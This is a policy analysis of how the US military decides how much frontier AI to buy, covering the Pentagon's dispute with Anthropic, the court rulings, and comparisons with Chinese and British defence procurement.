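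This is the closest thing in US law to a threat test for frontier AI, because the same officials must study the danger and say what resources they need. They are also well placed to act on their conclusions, because the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead both the committee and the board that connects the military's ranked problems to its budget.

The committee's schedule is less encouraging. The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee, and that same month it asked Congress for $46 billion for AI infrastructure, but the committee's report is not due until January 31, 2027. By law, the committee must meet every three months but does not have to publish anything before the report, so outsiders have little evidence of its progress. The report must include a public, unclassified version. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027,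 so it may not last long enough to revise its forecasts many times.

In the 2025 RAND paper *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd divide the dangers more finely. AGI might give one country a "wonder weapon," such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's defenses. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, by changing economies and the way militaries fight. It might help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction. It might act on its own, outside human control. And the pursuit of AGI might make the world less stable, even if nobody builds it.

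Only the wonder weapon and the shift in power give a country a clear reason to get AGI before its rivals do. Mitre and Predd point out that progress on one problem can make another worse. For instance, rushing to get the wonder weapon first could frighten a rival into rushing too, or into attacking before it falls behind.

### When AI itself is the threat

US officials name the danger of people losing control of AI, but usually briefly. In the March threat assessment, the intelligence agencies wrote that people must "maintain control of the machines" and that military uses of AI needed careful engineering before wide deployment. They did not say how people might lose control or how likely that was.

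AI misuse is easier to document than an AI taking over a military network. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators in March about an extortion operation the previous August in which the attackers used an AI tool against governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. Defenders can study an attack like this and buy protection against the next one. Estimates of the takeover risk depend much more on laboratory tests and argument, because there is no past case to study.

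On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as director of national intelligence. The announcement followed a meeting the week before with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The group is a task force, not a military unit. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, companies that run critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

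That list suggests an interest in what AI might do to Americans as well as in foreign rivals. Clayton also leads the work on foreign AI that Trump ordered in Memorandum 11, so he could in principle compare the two kinds of threat. It is too early to know whether he will, or whether the Pentagon will buy differently as a result.

### Defenses, restraint or more AI?

If AI is dangerous in itself, the rule for deciding how much to buy needs another term. The expected loss with capability *q* now has two parts:

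*L(q) = R(q) + A(q)*

*R(q)* is the expected loss from rivals and other attackers, which should fall as the military gets better AI. *A(q)* is the expected loss from accidents with the military's own AI, which may rise. The next unit is worth buying only if it reduces *R* by more than its price plus any increase in *A*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system costs $100 million and reduces the expected loss from rivals by $500 million, but adds a small chance of a $50 billion accident. The purchase breaks even if that chance is 0.8 percent, so the military should buy the system at 0.5 percent but not at 1 percent. Nobody can currently measure such a risk precisely enough to distinguish 0.5 percent from 1 percent, which is a good reason to pay for testing first.

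The sum also leaves out people who would suffer from an accident but have no say in the purchase, so a military that counts only its own losses will buy too much.

The threat of AI misuse mostly calls for defenses. Some of these, such as finding flaws in the military's own software, may require frontier models. Others, such as stockpiling medicine against a biological attack, involve little or no AI.

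The danger of losing control of an AI model is a stronger reason for restraint. A military could refuse to connect a model to weapons, wait for better tests, or seek an agreement with China. But a requirements process exists to justify buying things, and offices don't get larger budgets by proposing that the military wait, so officials are likely to use this threat to argue for purchases too.

In Memorandum 11, Trump told agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable, but he also ordered a plan for new computing facilities and faster adoption. One of his concerns about control was that an AI company might switch off or change a system that troops depend on. A contract can address that risk, but not the risk that a model ignores its instructions.

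Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, nevertheless saw the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance." That is the opposite of Small Wars Journal's reading. The text supports both readings, because Trump asked for speed and control without saying which should take priority.

Congress was similarly divided. In a legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 defense act, many of which focus on faster adoption. But the steering committee also has to propose guardrails that keep people in charge of decisions "to the extent practical," and consider how people could override an AI system. If the Pentagon made these guardrails binding, they would become requirements that some models fail, which would be a form of restraint, though probably a mild one.

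In a single speech, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall (2025) called for Manhattan Project-scale research on controlling AI, much faster military adoption, and a treaty with China. He thought the United States had to win a race with China for economic and military power, but said a separate race to AGI "cannot be won with China—only survived."

This distinction is useful but may be hard to maintain, because the same models and data centers serve both purposes. A country that buys them to win the military race also helps pay for the more dangerous race.

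### Is the race argument reasonable?

The main criticism of the race argument is that nothing could count against it, because the United States has to catch up if China is ahead, pull ahead if the two countries are level, and protect its lead if it is already ahead. During 2026, published estimates of the gap between them went from eight months to almost nothing and back, and none of them would have changed what the Pentagon's 30-day rule required.

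Public evidence is also unlikely to settle the matter the way satellite photographs settled the missile gap, so officials who want more money can keep pointing to what China might be hiding.

Defenders of the argument reply that this is why the United States cannot wait. Beall noted that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, would not need enrichment plants or leave traces of radiation, so there might be no clear warning. He compared this to the failure to foresee the September 11 attacks, and told policymakers that "every month of delay reduces your future choices." If AI starts to speed up its own development, a rival's small lead could grow before anyone confirms it exists.

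The defenders are right that proof is too high a standard, and the expected-loss rule does not require it. But their argument does not show what to buy. A short timeline would be as good a reason to hurry with security at AI companies, research on control or talks with Beijing as with data centers. The lack of visible signs also makes Beall's treaty harder to enforce.

Officials still need to estimate the threat, even if they accept that the estimate is uncertain. An AI program for network defense could have a "critical intelligence parameter," as weapon programs do, such as a score on a secret hacking test. The Pentagon would need a better model if intelligence suggested that China's best model had passed that score, but could use a cheaper one if China's model were well below it. People with security clearances could then check the claim about China's model, and a lower estimate could save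 money, as long as officials agreed in advance to act on it.

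## Does military demand shape what AI companies build?

If the Pentagon bought less frontier AI because of a lower threat estimate, AI companies would probably keep developing it at almost the same speed, because most of their money comes from investors and civilian customers.

### How big a customer is the Pentagon?

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contract documents, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from combat to logistics, and the prototypes became the basis for AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

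Anthropic's agreement covered two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year on average. In February 2026 the company said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the agreement would be at most about 0.7 percent of that. OpenAI reported a rate of about $20 billion at the end of 2025, so $200 million would be 1 percent even if the Pentagon spent it all in one year. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, it would be about 0.05 percent. These shares exclude revenue from military users who reach the models through contractors such as Palantir.

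| Amount | Size | Multiple of one $200 million agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings of the four 2025 agreements | $0.8 billion | 4 |
| Ceiling of the Army's 2025 contract with Palantir | $10 billion | 50 |
| Pentagon's unfunded request for AI infrastructure | $46 billion | 230 |
| Venture funding for leading AI model companies, first quarter of 2026 | $178 billion | 890 |
| Capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast for 2026 | About $500 billion | 2,500 |
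| Anthropic's commitments to buy computing | About $800 billion | 4,000 |

The venture funding figure comes from *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* (Green, 2026). The figure for Anthropic's commitments comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public. The multiples are rough because the table mixes contract ceilings, yearly budgets and multi-year commitments, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

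The bigger military contracts mostly go to other companies. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) lists the Palantir contract and a cloud computing deal worth up to $9 billion, shared by Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. It also explains that nobody can give a reliable total for military AI spending, because the software is often a small part of a larger weapon and intelligence agencies keep much of their spending secret.

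A rough calculation shows how little a cap on military purchases would slow the frontier. Suppose the computing used to train the best models grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a company loses a share *s* of its budget and cuts computing by the same share. It reaches any given level of computing later by

*delay = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)* years

Assuming that computing quadruples every year, losing 1 percent of its budget would delay a company by less than three days, and losing 10 percent would delay it by about four weeks. The actual delay could be shorter if investors replaced the money, or longer if losing the Pentagon's business scared off other customers.

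### When the military was the main buyer

The market for early computer chips was very different. Texas Instruments and Fairchild largely used their own money to invent the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of material. But the first circuits were expensive, and few civilian customers wanted them. According to John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), military and space programs bought all US production in 1962, when the average price was $50. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33 and the government's share to 37 percent.

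Government purchases still grew about 29-fold while the government's share of the market shrank, because total sales rose from $4 million to $312 million. The early orders, many of them for the Minuteman missile and the Apollo spacecraft, gave manufacturers a reason to build factories and learn to make chips cheaply. A strict cost test in 1962 could have delayed the industry, because nobody else was ready to pay $50 a chip.

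Frontier AI already had a large civilian market when it reached the Pentagon. A closer parallel today is software for controlling armed drone swarms, which few civilians want.

The military also influences how companies adapt their general models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic developed for national security customers. It became available to the Pentagon in March 2025, and by January 2026 its terms allowed some work that the commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations. The order also describes a health agency that used the ordinary commercial model and found that it refused some prompts. A small customer can get changes like these because adapting a model costs much less than developing one.

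### Could the state become more important?

To gain more influence over frontier AI, a government would have to do more than buy subscriptions. It has four main options, and each would need a different kind of requirement.

| Option | What the state would gain | What the requirement would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Own the computing | Capacity that a company cannot withdraw | A forecast of secret work, and why rented computing cannot handle it |
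| Train its own models | Control over the model and its training data | A task that no adapted commercial model can do |
| Guarantee purchases | A product that companies would not otherwise develop | A quantity, a price and a minimum performance |
| Take control of a company | Priority over other customers, or power over its decisions | An essential need that ordinary contracts cannot meet |

Of its options, the administration has pursued owning computing most openly. In addition to the Pentagon's budget request, Trump ordered a computing plan in Memorandum 11 that covers high-security facilities and a range for testing AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). But even if the government owns the computers, it still needs a license for the model it runs on them.

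Green, an Army acquisition officer, argues that the military services have neither the time nor the resources to train models that match the best commercial ones, and should rent those models and write their own applications. He used AI agents to build a searchable collection of procurement law and regulations in two weekends, at a cost of about $1,700 in model use. He estimates that a contractor would have charged at least $840,000. This is only one prototype, and Green calculated the costs himself, but it suggests that cheaper software could increase the military's demand for good models.

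A narrower model is more realistic. For example, a government could train one on secret weapons data. It would then only need to show that the model did a particular job better than an adapted commercial model.

**A purchase guarantee** matters only when civilian demand is too weak. If developing a product costs *F* and the company expects to earn *π* from other customers, the state has to promise at least

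*G = F − π*

Suppose a general model costs $5 billion to develop and should earn $8 billion from civilian customers. The company will build it without any state guarantee. If a version for secret networks costs another $500 million and has no civilian buyers, the company will build it only if the state covers the full $500 million. Guarantees can therefore change which specialized versions exist, but they would have to be enormous to change how fast companies develop general models.

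A government can take control of a company without nationalizing it. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before others. It is unclear whether the law could force an AI company to remove limits on how customers use its model. An outright seizure would be even harder, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, even during the Korean War.

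In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Navy officer Sean Lavelle argues that if advanced AI makes good designs plentiful, factories, test ranges and communication networks will become the bottleneck. He says the military should therefore pay for those and let companies build the models. This division of labor makes sense as long as companies will sell the military what they build.

### A Manhattan Project for AI?

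In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority rating for scarce supplies. The proposal thus relied mostly on guaranteed purchases and priority orders, and did not require a government laboratory to do all the work.

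The case for such a program is that a single, well-guarded project could pool computing, protect models from theft and keep officials closely involved in dangerous research. Competing companies have less reason to do any of these things. But critics complained that the commission offered little evidence of a similar Chinese program, so the proposal would do badly on a strict threat test.

The need for government money is also a weaker argument for a state project than it was in 1942. The original Manhattan Project cost roughly $35 billion in today's dollars, and three technology companies planned to spend about 14 times that in 2026 alone. Several companies are already trying to build AGI, whereas none would have built an atomic bomb for civilian customers.

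Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a more serious objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that China would try to stop the United States from gaining a permanent advantage. A project of that size would be hard to hide, and China could steal the results, sabotage the training with cyberattacks or even attack the data centers. The same threats would deter China from seeking such an advantage itself. They called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They did not want the United States to stop developing AI, and supported more domestic chip manufacturing.

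Their argument depends on each country being able to tell when the other is close to a dangerous breakthrough, which is difficult when governments cannot even agree on how far apart today's models are. The argument also applies to private companies, because a rival that would sabotage a government project to prevent American dominance has much the same reason to sabotage a company about to achieve it. Leaving the work to business therefore does not remove the danger, though an official crash program would be more provocative because it would make the state's intentions explicit.

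The government has since started a project with similar rhetoric but a different purpose. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It is supposed to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models for research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. Officials had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to demonstrate the system on one of them.

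Under the Genesis Mission, the government trains AI models on its own computers, but AGI is not the mission's stated goal. Its list of challenges works somewhat like a set of requirements, because officials can judge the models against each problem. The mission also relies on industry, and in December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia.

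### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon accounts for a small share of AI companies' revenue, so they have some freedom to refuse its terms. Anthropic refused them in 2026 and lost its place as a military supplier.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, while the company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

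Hegseth generalized the demand in his January AI strategy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they treated Claude as both dangerous and essential.

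Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that Congress wrote to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems.

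The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders cannot depend on a supplier's permission during a war. The government that decides how to fight is elected, unlike Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more mildly that a company may decline the government's business, but one that supplies a critical system should not keep control over lawful military uses.

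Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI made possible. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or shut down a model it had already delivered, so its limits on use existed only in the contract.

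Both sides have a point about the limits. Anthropic knows a lot about where its model fails, but militaries normally do their own testing to decide whether a weapon is reliable enough. On surveillance, the company was trying to fill what it saw as a gap in the law, which is ordinarily Congress's job. Still, a seller can usually decide what it won't sell, and the buyer can go elsewhere. The claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own product is much harder to support. On March 4, the day the company received the formal notice, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

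### What did the courts decide?

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing official policy, denied it a fair process and had no reasonable basis for calling it a supply-chain risk. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

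On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority thought the Pentagon's decision was reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. A promise in a contract could not cause such a failure by itself, though a model's built-in refusals conceivably could.

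Anthropic therefore remains shut out of the military procurements that the second designation covers, but other agencies and contractors' civilian work are open to it. On October 13, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

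### Can a supplier cap military demand?

Anthropic's terms changed which models the Pentagon bought, but there is no sign that they reduced how much AI it used. In May, the number of suppliers approved for the most secret networks appeared to rise from one to eight. The formal increase may have been smaller, because Toh and Ayoub had reported in March that xAI's Grok was already certified for classified systems. In practice, the military had relied on Claude. Michael later called that reliance a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any single company can fall behind.

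Pentagon offices had orders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1, but the work was unfinished when the deadline passed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. He had reason to praise the replacements, and no public test compares the models on military work.

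Some officials still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it offered for finding and fixing security flaws. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. In June other agencies were asking for it too, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). Excluding a leading supplier is especially harmful in a contest such as cyber defense.

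One company's refusal limits what the military can get only if the other companies also refuse or cannot match its product. When Google left Project Maven in 2018, Palantir took over much of the work. A joint refusal is less likely now because Trump told agencies in Memorandum 11 to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to disable an AI system the government relies on. A joint refusal is still possible, though. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

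The punishment of Anthropic may influence other companies more than the contracts do. Anthropic stood to receive at most $200 million from its 2025 agreement, but says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company listed the Pentagon among the risks to investors in its October share filing. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that any US company could now face punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

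"Any lawful use" is also, in effect, a requirement, but Hegseth did not tie it to a specific threat or weigh its benefits against the harm of losing a supplier. The requirement cut the Pentagon off from most of one leading company's models just as he was demanding the latest models within 30 days.

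## Do other countries test military demand differently?

Chinese leaders plan what their military needs around a particular opponent and place, with few outside checks on cost. British ministers publicly name the threats that worry them, then argue with the Treasury (the finance ministry) about what the country can afford.

| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who states the need | The military services; the JROC ranks joint problems | The Central Military Commission, in secret plans | The government, in a published review; then military commands |
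| Whether it must name a threat | No, an operational problem is enough | Yes for overall strategy; unknown for each purchase | Yes for overall strategy; not for each purchase |
| Who checks the cost | The Pentagon's cost office, Congress and GAO | Offices inside the military and the party | The Ministry of Defence, the Treasury and the National Audit Office |
| Stated speed for AI | 30 days from a model's release to its deployment | Often three to six months from contract to delivery | Three months to sign a contract |

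The speeds in the last row cannot show which country is fastest, because they cover different stages of a purchase. All three are also targets or deadlines, not records of what happened.

### Who decides what China's military needs?

The Central Military Commission, which President Xi Jinping chairs, commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It also oversees the Military Strategic Guidelines, which turn leaders' views of foreign threats into plans for the PLA. *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization* (Cheung, 2023) describes four decisions in the guidelines: who the main opponent is, where a war is most likely, what kind of war to prepare for, and how the PLA should develop. Planners may choose only one main location, which has been Taiwan since the early 1990s. China has not publicly named its main opponent since the 1980s, but some internal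 PLA writings suggest it has been the United States since the 2000s.

This is closer to threat-based planning than the US system has been since 2001. The Commission's Equipment Development Department writes the national weapons strategy, and its planners look up to 20 years ahead. But the detailed equipment plans are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether each weapon or AI tool has to address a named threat.

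Doctrine creates a more general demand for AI. Chinese leaders describe military modernization as a move from machines to networks and then to "intelligentized" warfare. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the PLA's core operating concept involves using AI to find and strike weak points in an enemy's military systems. A Chinese officer who wants to buy AI therefore does not have to show that the force needs AI in general, and neither does an American officer under Hegseth's strategy.

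Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA wants AI to help commanders make decisions partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers, a reason that has little to do with an enemy.

Foreign shocks have sped up Chinese programs, much as Sputnik sped up American ones. China set up its 995 Project to develop major weapons after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. *Going on the Offensive* (De La Bruyere and Picarsic, 2026) describes two civilian examples from a group of national technology projects that began in 2006. Chinese sources trace a large-aircraft project to 2000, when Israel decided to stop cooperating with China on early-warning planes. They also suggest that China launched a chip and software project sooner because Microsoft had begun blacking out the screens of people using pirated Windows. In both cases the danger was dependence on a foreign supplier,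 which resembles the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. The Chinese accounts may oversimplify the projects' origins.

### Who checks the cost in China?

In 2016, Xi broke up the powerful department that had run weapons research and buying. The PLA also introduced online bidding and pricing rules. But *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) argues that oversight is still weak. Ten state-owned conglomerates dominate the defense industry, and their executives hold high enough political rank to influence the officials who buy from them. The resulting contracts often have vague specifications and flexible deadlines, and no independent legislature reviews them.

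Chinese officials do apply some cost tests. Companies compete for many AI contracts, and Cheung thinks offices almost certainly compete for funding in each five-year plan. But competitive bidding mainly tests whether a supplier's price is low, not whether the purchase is worth making.

Outsiders cannot check the larger choices because China does not publish a budget for defense research. Cheung could only roughly estimate the 2011 figure from a study of the central government's science spending. The security agencies that kept their figures secret apparently accounted for about $17 billion of that spending, equal to 18 percent of the official defense budget.

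Corruption has also disrupted the equipment system. In mid-2023, Xi began an anti-corruption campaign that has become China's biggest military purge in half a century, according to The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026). One early target was Li Shangfu, a defense minister who had previously run the Equipment Development Department.

In late 2025, Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of China's Central Military Commission, called for tighter budget controls and stricter procurement. The removal of Zhang and another general in August 2026 left the seven-member commission with two active members, including Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). In September, the party and the military expelled both men for alleged disloyalty and corruption, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two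 top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

The purge could slow purchases if officials become afraid to approve risky ones. It could also reduce waste. There is no good public measurement of either effect, but small AI purchases seem to have continued. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) counted 1,249 AI-related contract awards between May and December 2024, up from 1,039 in the same months of 2023. Large weapons programs may have suffered more.

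### What do Chinese procurement notices show?

The best public evidence of Chinese military demand for AI comes from the PLA's public requests for bids. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has done the largest studies of these requests. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, and read many of those about command, intelligence, surveillance, communications and cyber operations.

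Many requests seemed aimed at American strengths. PLA units wanted better ways to detect US ships and submarines and to interfere with satellites. Other requests involved routine work, such as monitoring networks. Most budgets were fairly small and the deadlines short, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons.

McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 award notices from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The table covers suppliers that won at least two contracts.

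| Type of supplier | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Companies that reported no state ownership won the most PLA contracts, 764, though some probably have hidden ties to the state. State-owned companies won the larger contracts. Most of the newer suppliers were founded after 2010, so the PLA is buying from outside its traditional defense industry, at least for small projects.

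Counts of Chinese AI contracts depend heavily on what researchers include. CSET's definition covers virtual reality, autonomous vehicles and data collection as well as AI models. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) found only 1,617 AI tenders among more than 850,000 procurement records since 2020, because it searched for two Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence." An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), examined nearly 350 contracts from 2020. Comparing that figure with later counts would exaggerate the growth in AI contracts.

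### Is the PLA buying frontier models?

Some Chinese units want models from the country's leading AI companies. In six months of 2025, dozens of procurement documents called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek use in PRC military and public security systems*. Reuters also reviewed tenders but could not verify all of those Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025). Its own count for the year was about a dozen (Taiwan News, 2025).

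*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes several requests from the Chinese military (PLA). One unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents and analyze flight paths, and another wanted it to help control a group of uncrewed vehicles. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which US export rules restrict, to run versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for research on infrared and electromagnetic signals. Those versions were much smaller than DeepSeek's largest model, so the laboratory apparently did not need the best model available, though other units may have different needs.

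The value of a contract is also a poor measure of how good the model is. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models for free, so a unit may pay only for computers and for connecting the software to its own systems. A military could therefore use good models widely on a small budget.

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by March a unit in Anhui province had issued a notice seeking a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek, including for "intelligent attack." If delivery took three to six months, the unit would have had the system about five to eight months after R1's release, plus the time needed to choose a supplier. ChatGPT took almost seven months to reach GenAI.mil after OpenAI announced the plan. These examples may not be typical, but they do not suggest that China is dramatically faster than the United States.

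It is also unclear whether the Anhui unit ever received a working system. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests had led to useful products. The extent of China's AI weapons deployment is a state secret, according to a Reuters review in The Jerusalem Post.

### The United Kingdom's faster targets

The British government's Strategic Defence Review, led by outside experts and published in June 2025, treated Russia as the most immediate threat and China as a sophisticated, persistent challenge. A government summary, *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), described the threats as more serious and less predictable than at any time since the Cold War.

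The main AI commitment is a Digital Targeting Web, which would connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and use AI to help choose targets. The Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* promises more than £1 billion for it and justifies the spending with lessons from Ukraine. Officials wanted a basic version in 2026 and the full system in 2027, according to Burges Salmon's *AI and defence insights from the Strategic Defence Review 2025*.

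The lessons from Ukraine provide an operational problem here, much as the large volume of drone video did for Project Maven. They are a good reason to want faster targeting, but not necessarily a frontier model.

British procurement has been very slow. A member of the review team wrote in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) that projects worth more than £20 million took an average of 6.5 years. Digital projects had also lost money to older equipment programs. The new targets, which techUK's *Defence tech and the Strategic Defence Review* sets out, depend on the kind of purchase:

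- two years to sign a contract for a major platform, such as a ship
- one year for upgrades, such as new sensors, down from three
- three months for commercial technology, such as software

The reviewers also wanted the ministry to spend at least 10 percent of its equipment budget on new technology each year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Changing Face of UK Defence and Security*. A strict threat test would limit spending, but under this minimum officials would have to find something new to buy even if no particular threat required it.

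Meeting the targets will be difficult. RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* points out that Britain has been trying to fix procurement almost continuously, and that faster buying needs a cultural change that the defense system has struggled to make. Even if a contract is signed within three months, the software may still need testing and security approval.

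### What has Britain funded?

The UK government created UK Defence Innovation, which has £400 million a year to bring new technology into use. It also set up a £900 million framework agreement under which 26 suppliers can provide AI decision tools for ASGARD, an army targeting program, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). A framework agreement normally sets terms and a maximum value, so the army may spend much less than £900 million.

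The Defence Investment Plan, meant to pay for the whole review, took another year. A funding dispute delayed it for months and led Defence Secretary John Healey to resign, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Britain’s defence plan amid £28bn funding gap* (2026). The plan, published on June 30, 2026, covers nearly £298 billion over four years, including £15 billion in new money (Bahtić, *UK scaling up for a new kind of warfare*, 2026).

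About £5 billion of this will go to drones and autonomous systems (Singsit, 2026, *UK unveils long-delayed defence plan with £5bn drone investment*). That is 1.7 percent of the total, and much of it will pay for aircraft and other hardware, not AI models. Still, ministers protected drone spending while reportedly shelving a new destroyer and delaying a purchase of F-35A fighters. US Senate appropriators did nearly the opposite, adding F-35s and offering a small fraction of the requested drone money.

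The cost test clearly delayed Britain's plan. It is harder to say whether it reduced spending on AI, because the government has not published what it would have spent without the shortage. In October, Army Technology's *The UK Defence Investment Plan remains unclear* (2026) still questioned the plan's details.

Britain is also using AI purchases to support its own industry. On December 2, ministers announced the first two winners of a program to back British AI companies (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). Many PLA notices similarly require domestic technology. Such rules can protect a military against the loss of a foreign supplier, but may also prevent it from buying the best model.

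### Does China buy more AI, or only hide its delays?

Public evidence does not show that China buys more military AI, though a government without an open cost test might, because no auditor or legislature can stop it. China's published contract awards for military AI came to roughly $270 million a year, out of total military spending that McFaul and colleagues put at several hundred billion dollars. But the awards total excludes secret contracts and those without a listed price, so actual spending could be many times higher.

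The case for hidden delays is a little stronger. Liao and Arostegui report that the PLA normally allows three years to develop important projects and two years for ordinary ones, but does not publish how long procurement takes. They also cite slow progress on better engines for the J-20, a stealth fighter. An engine is much harder to develop than an AI tool, so this example is better evidence about the weapons industry than about software. But it shows that a project with strong political support can still run late.

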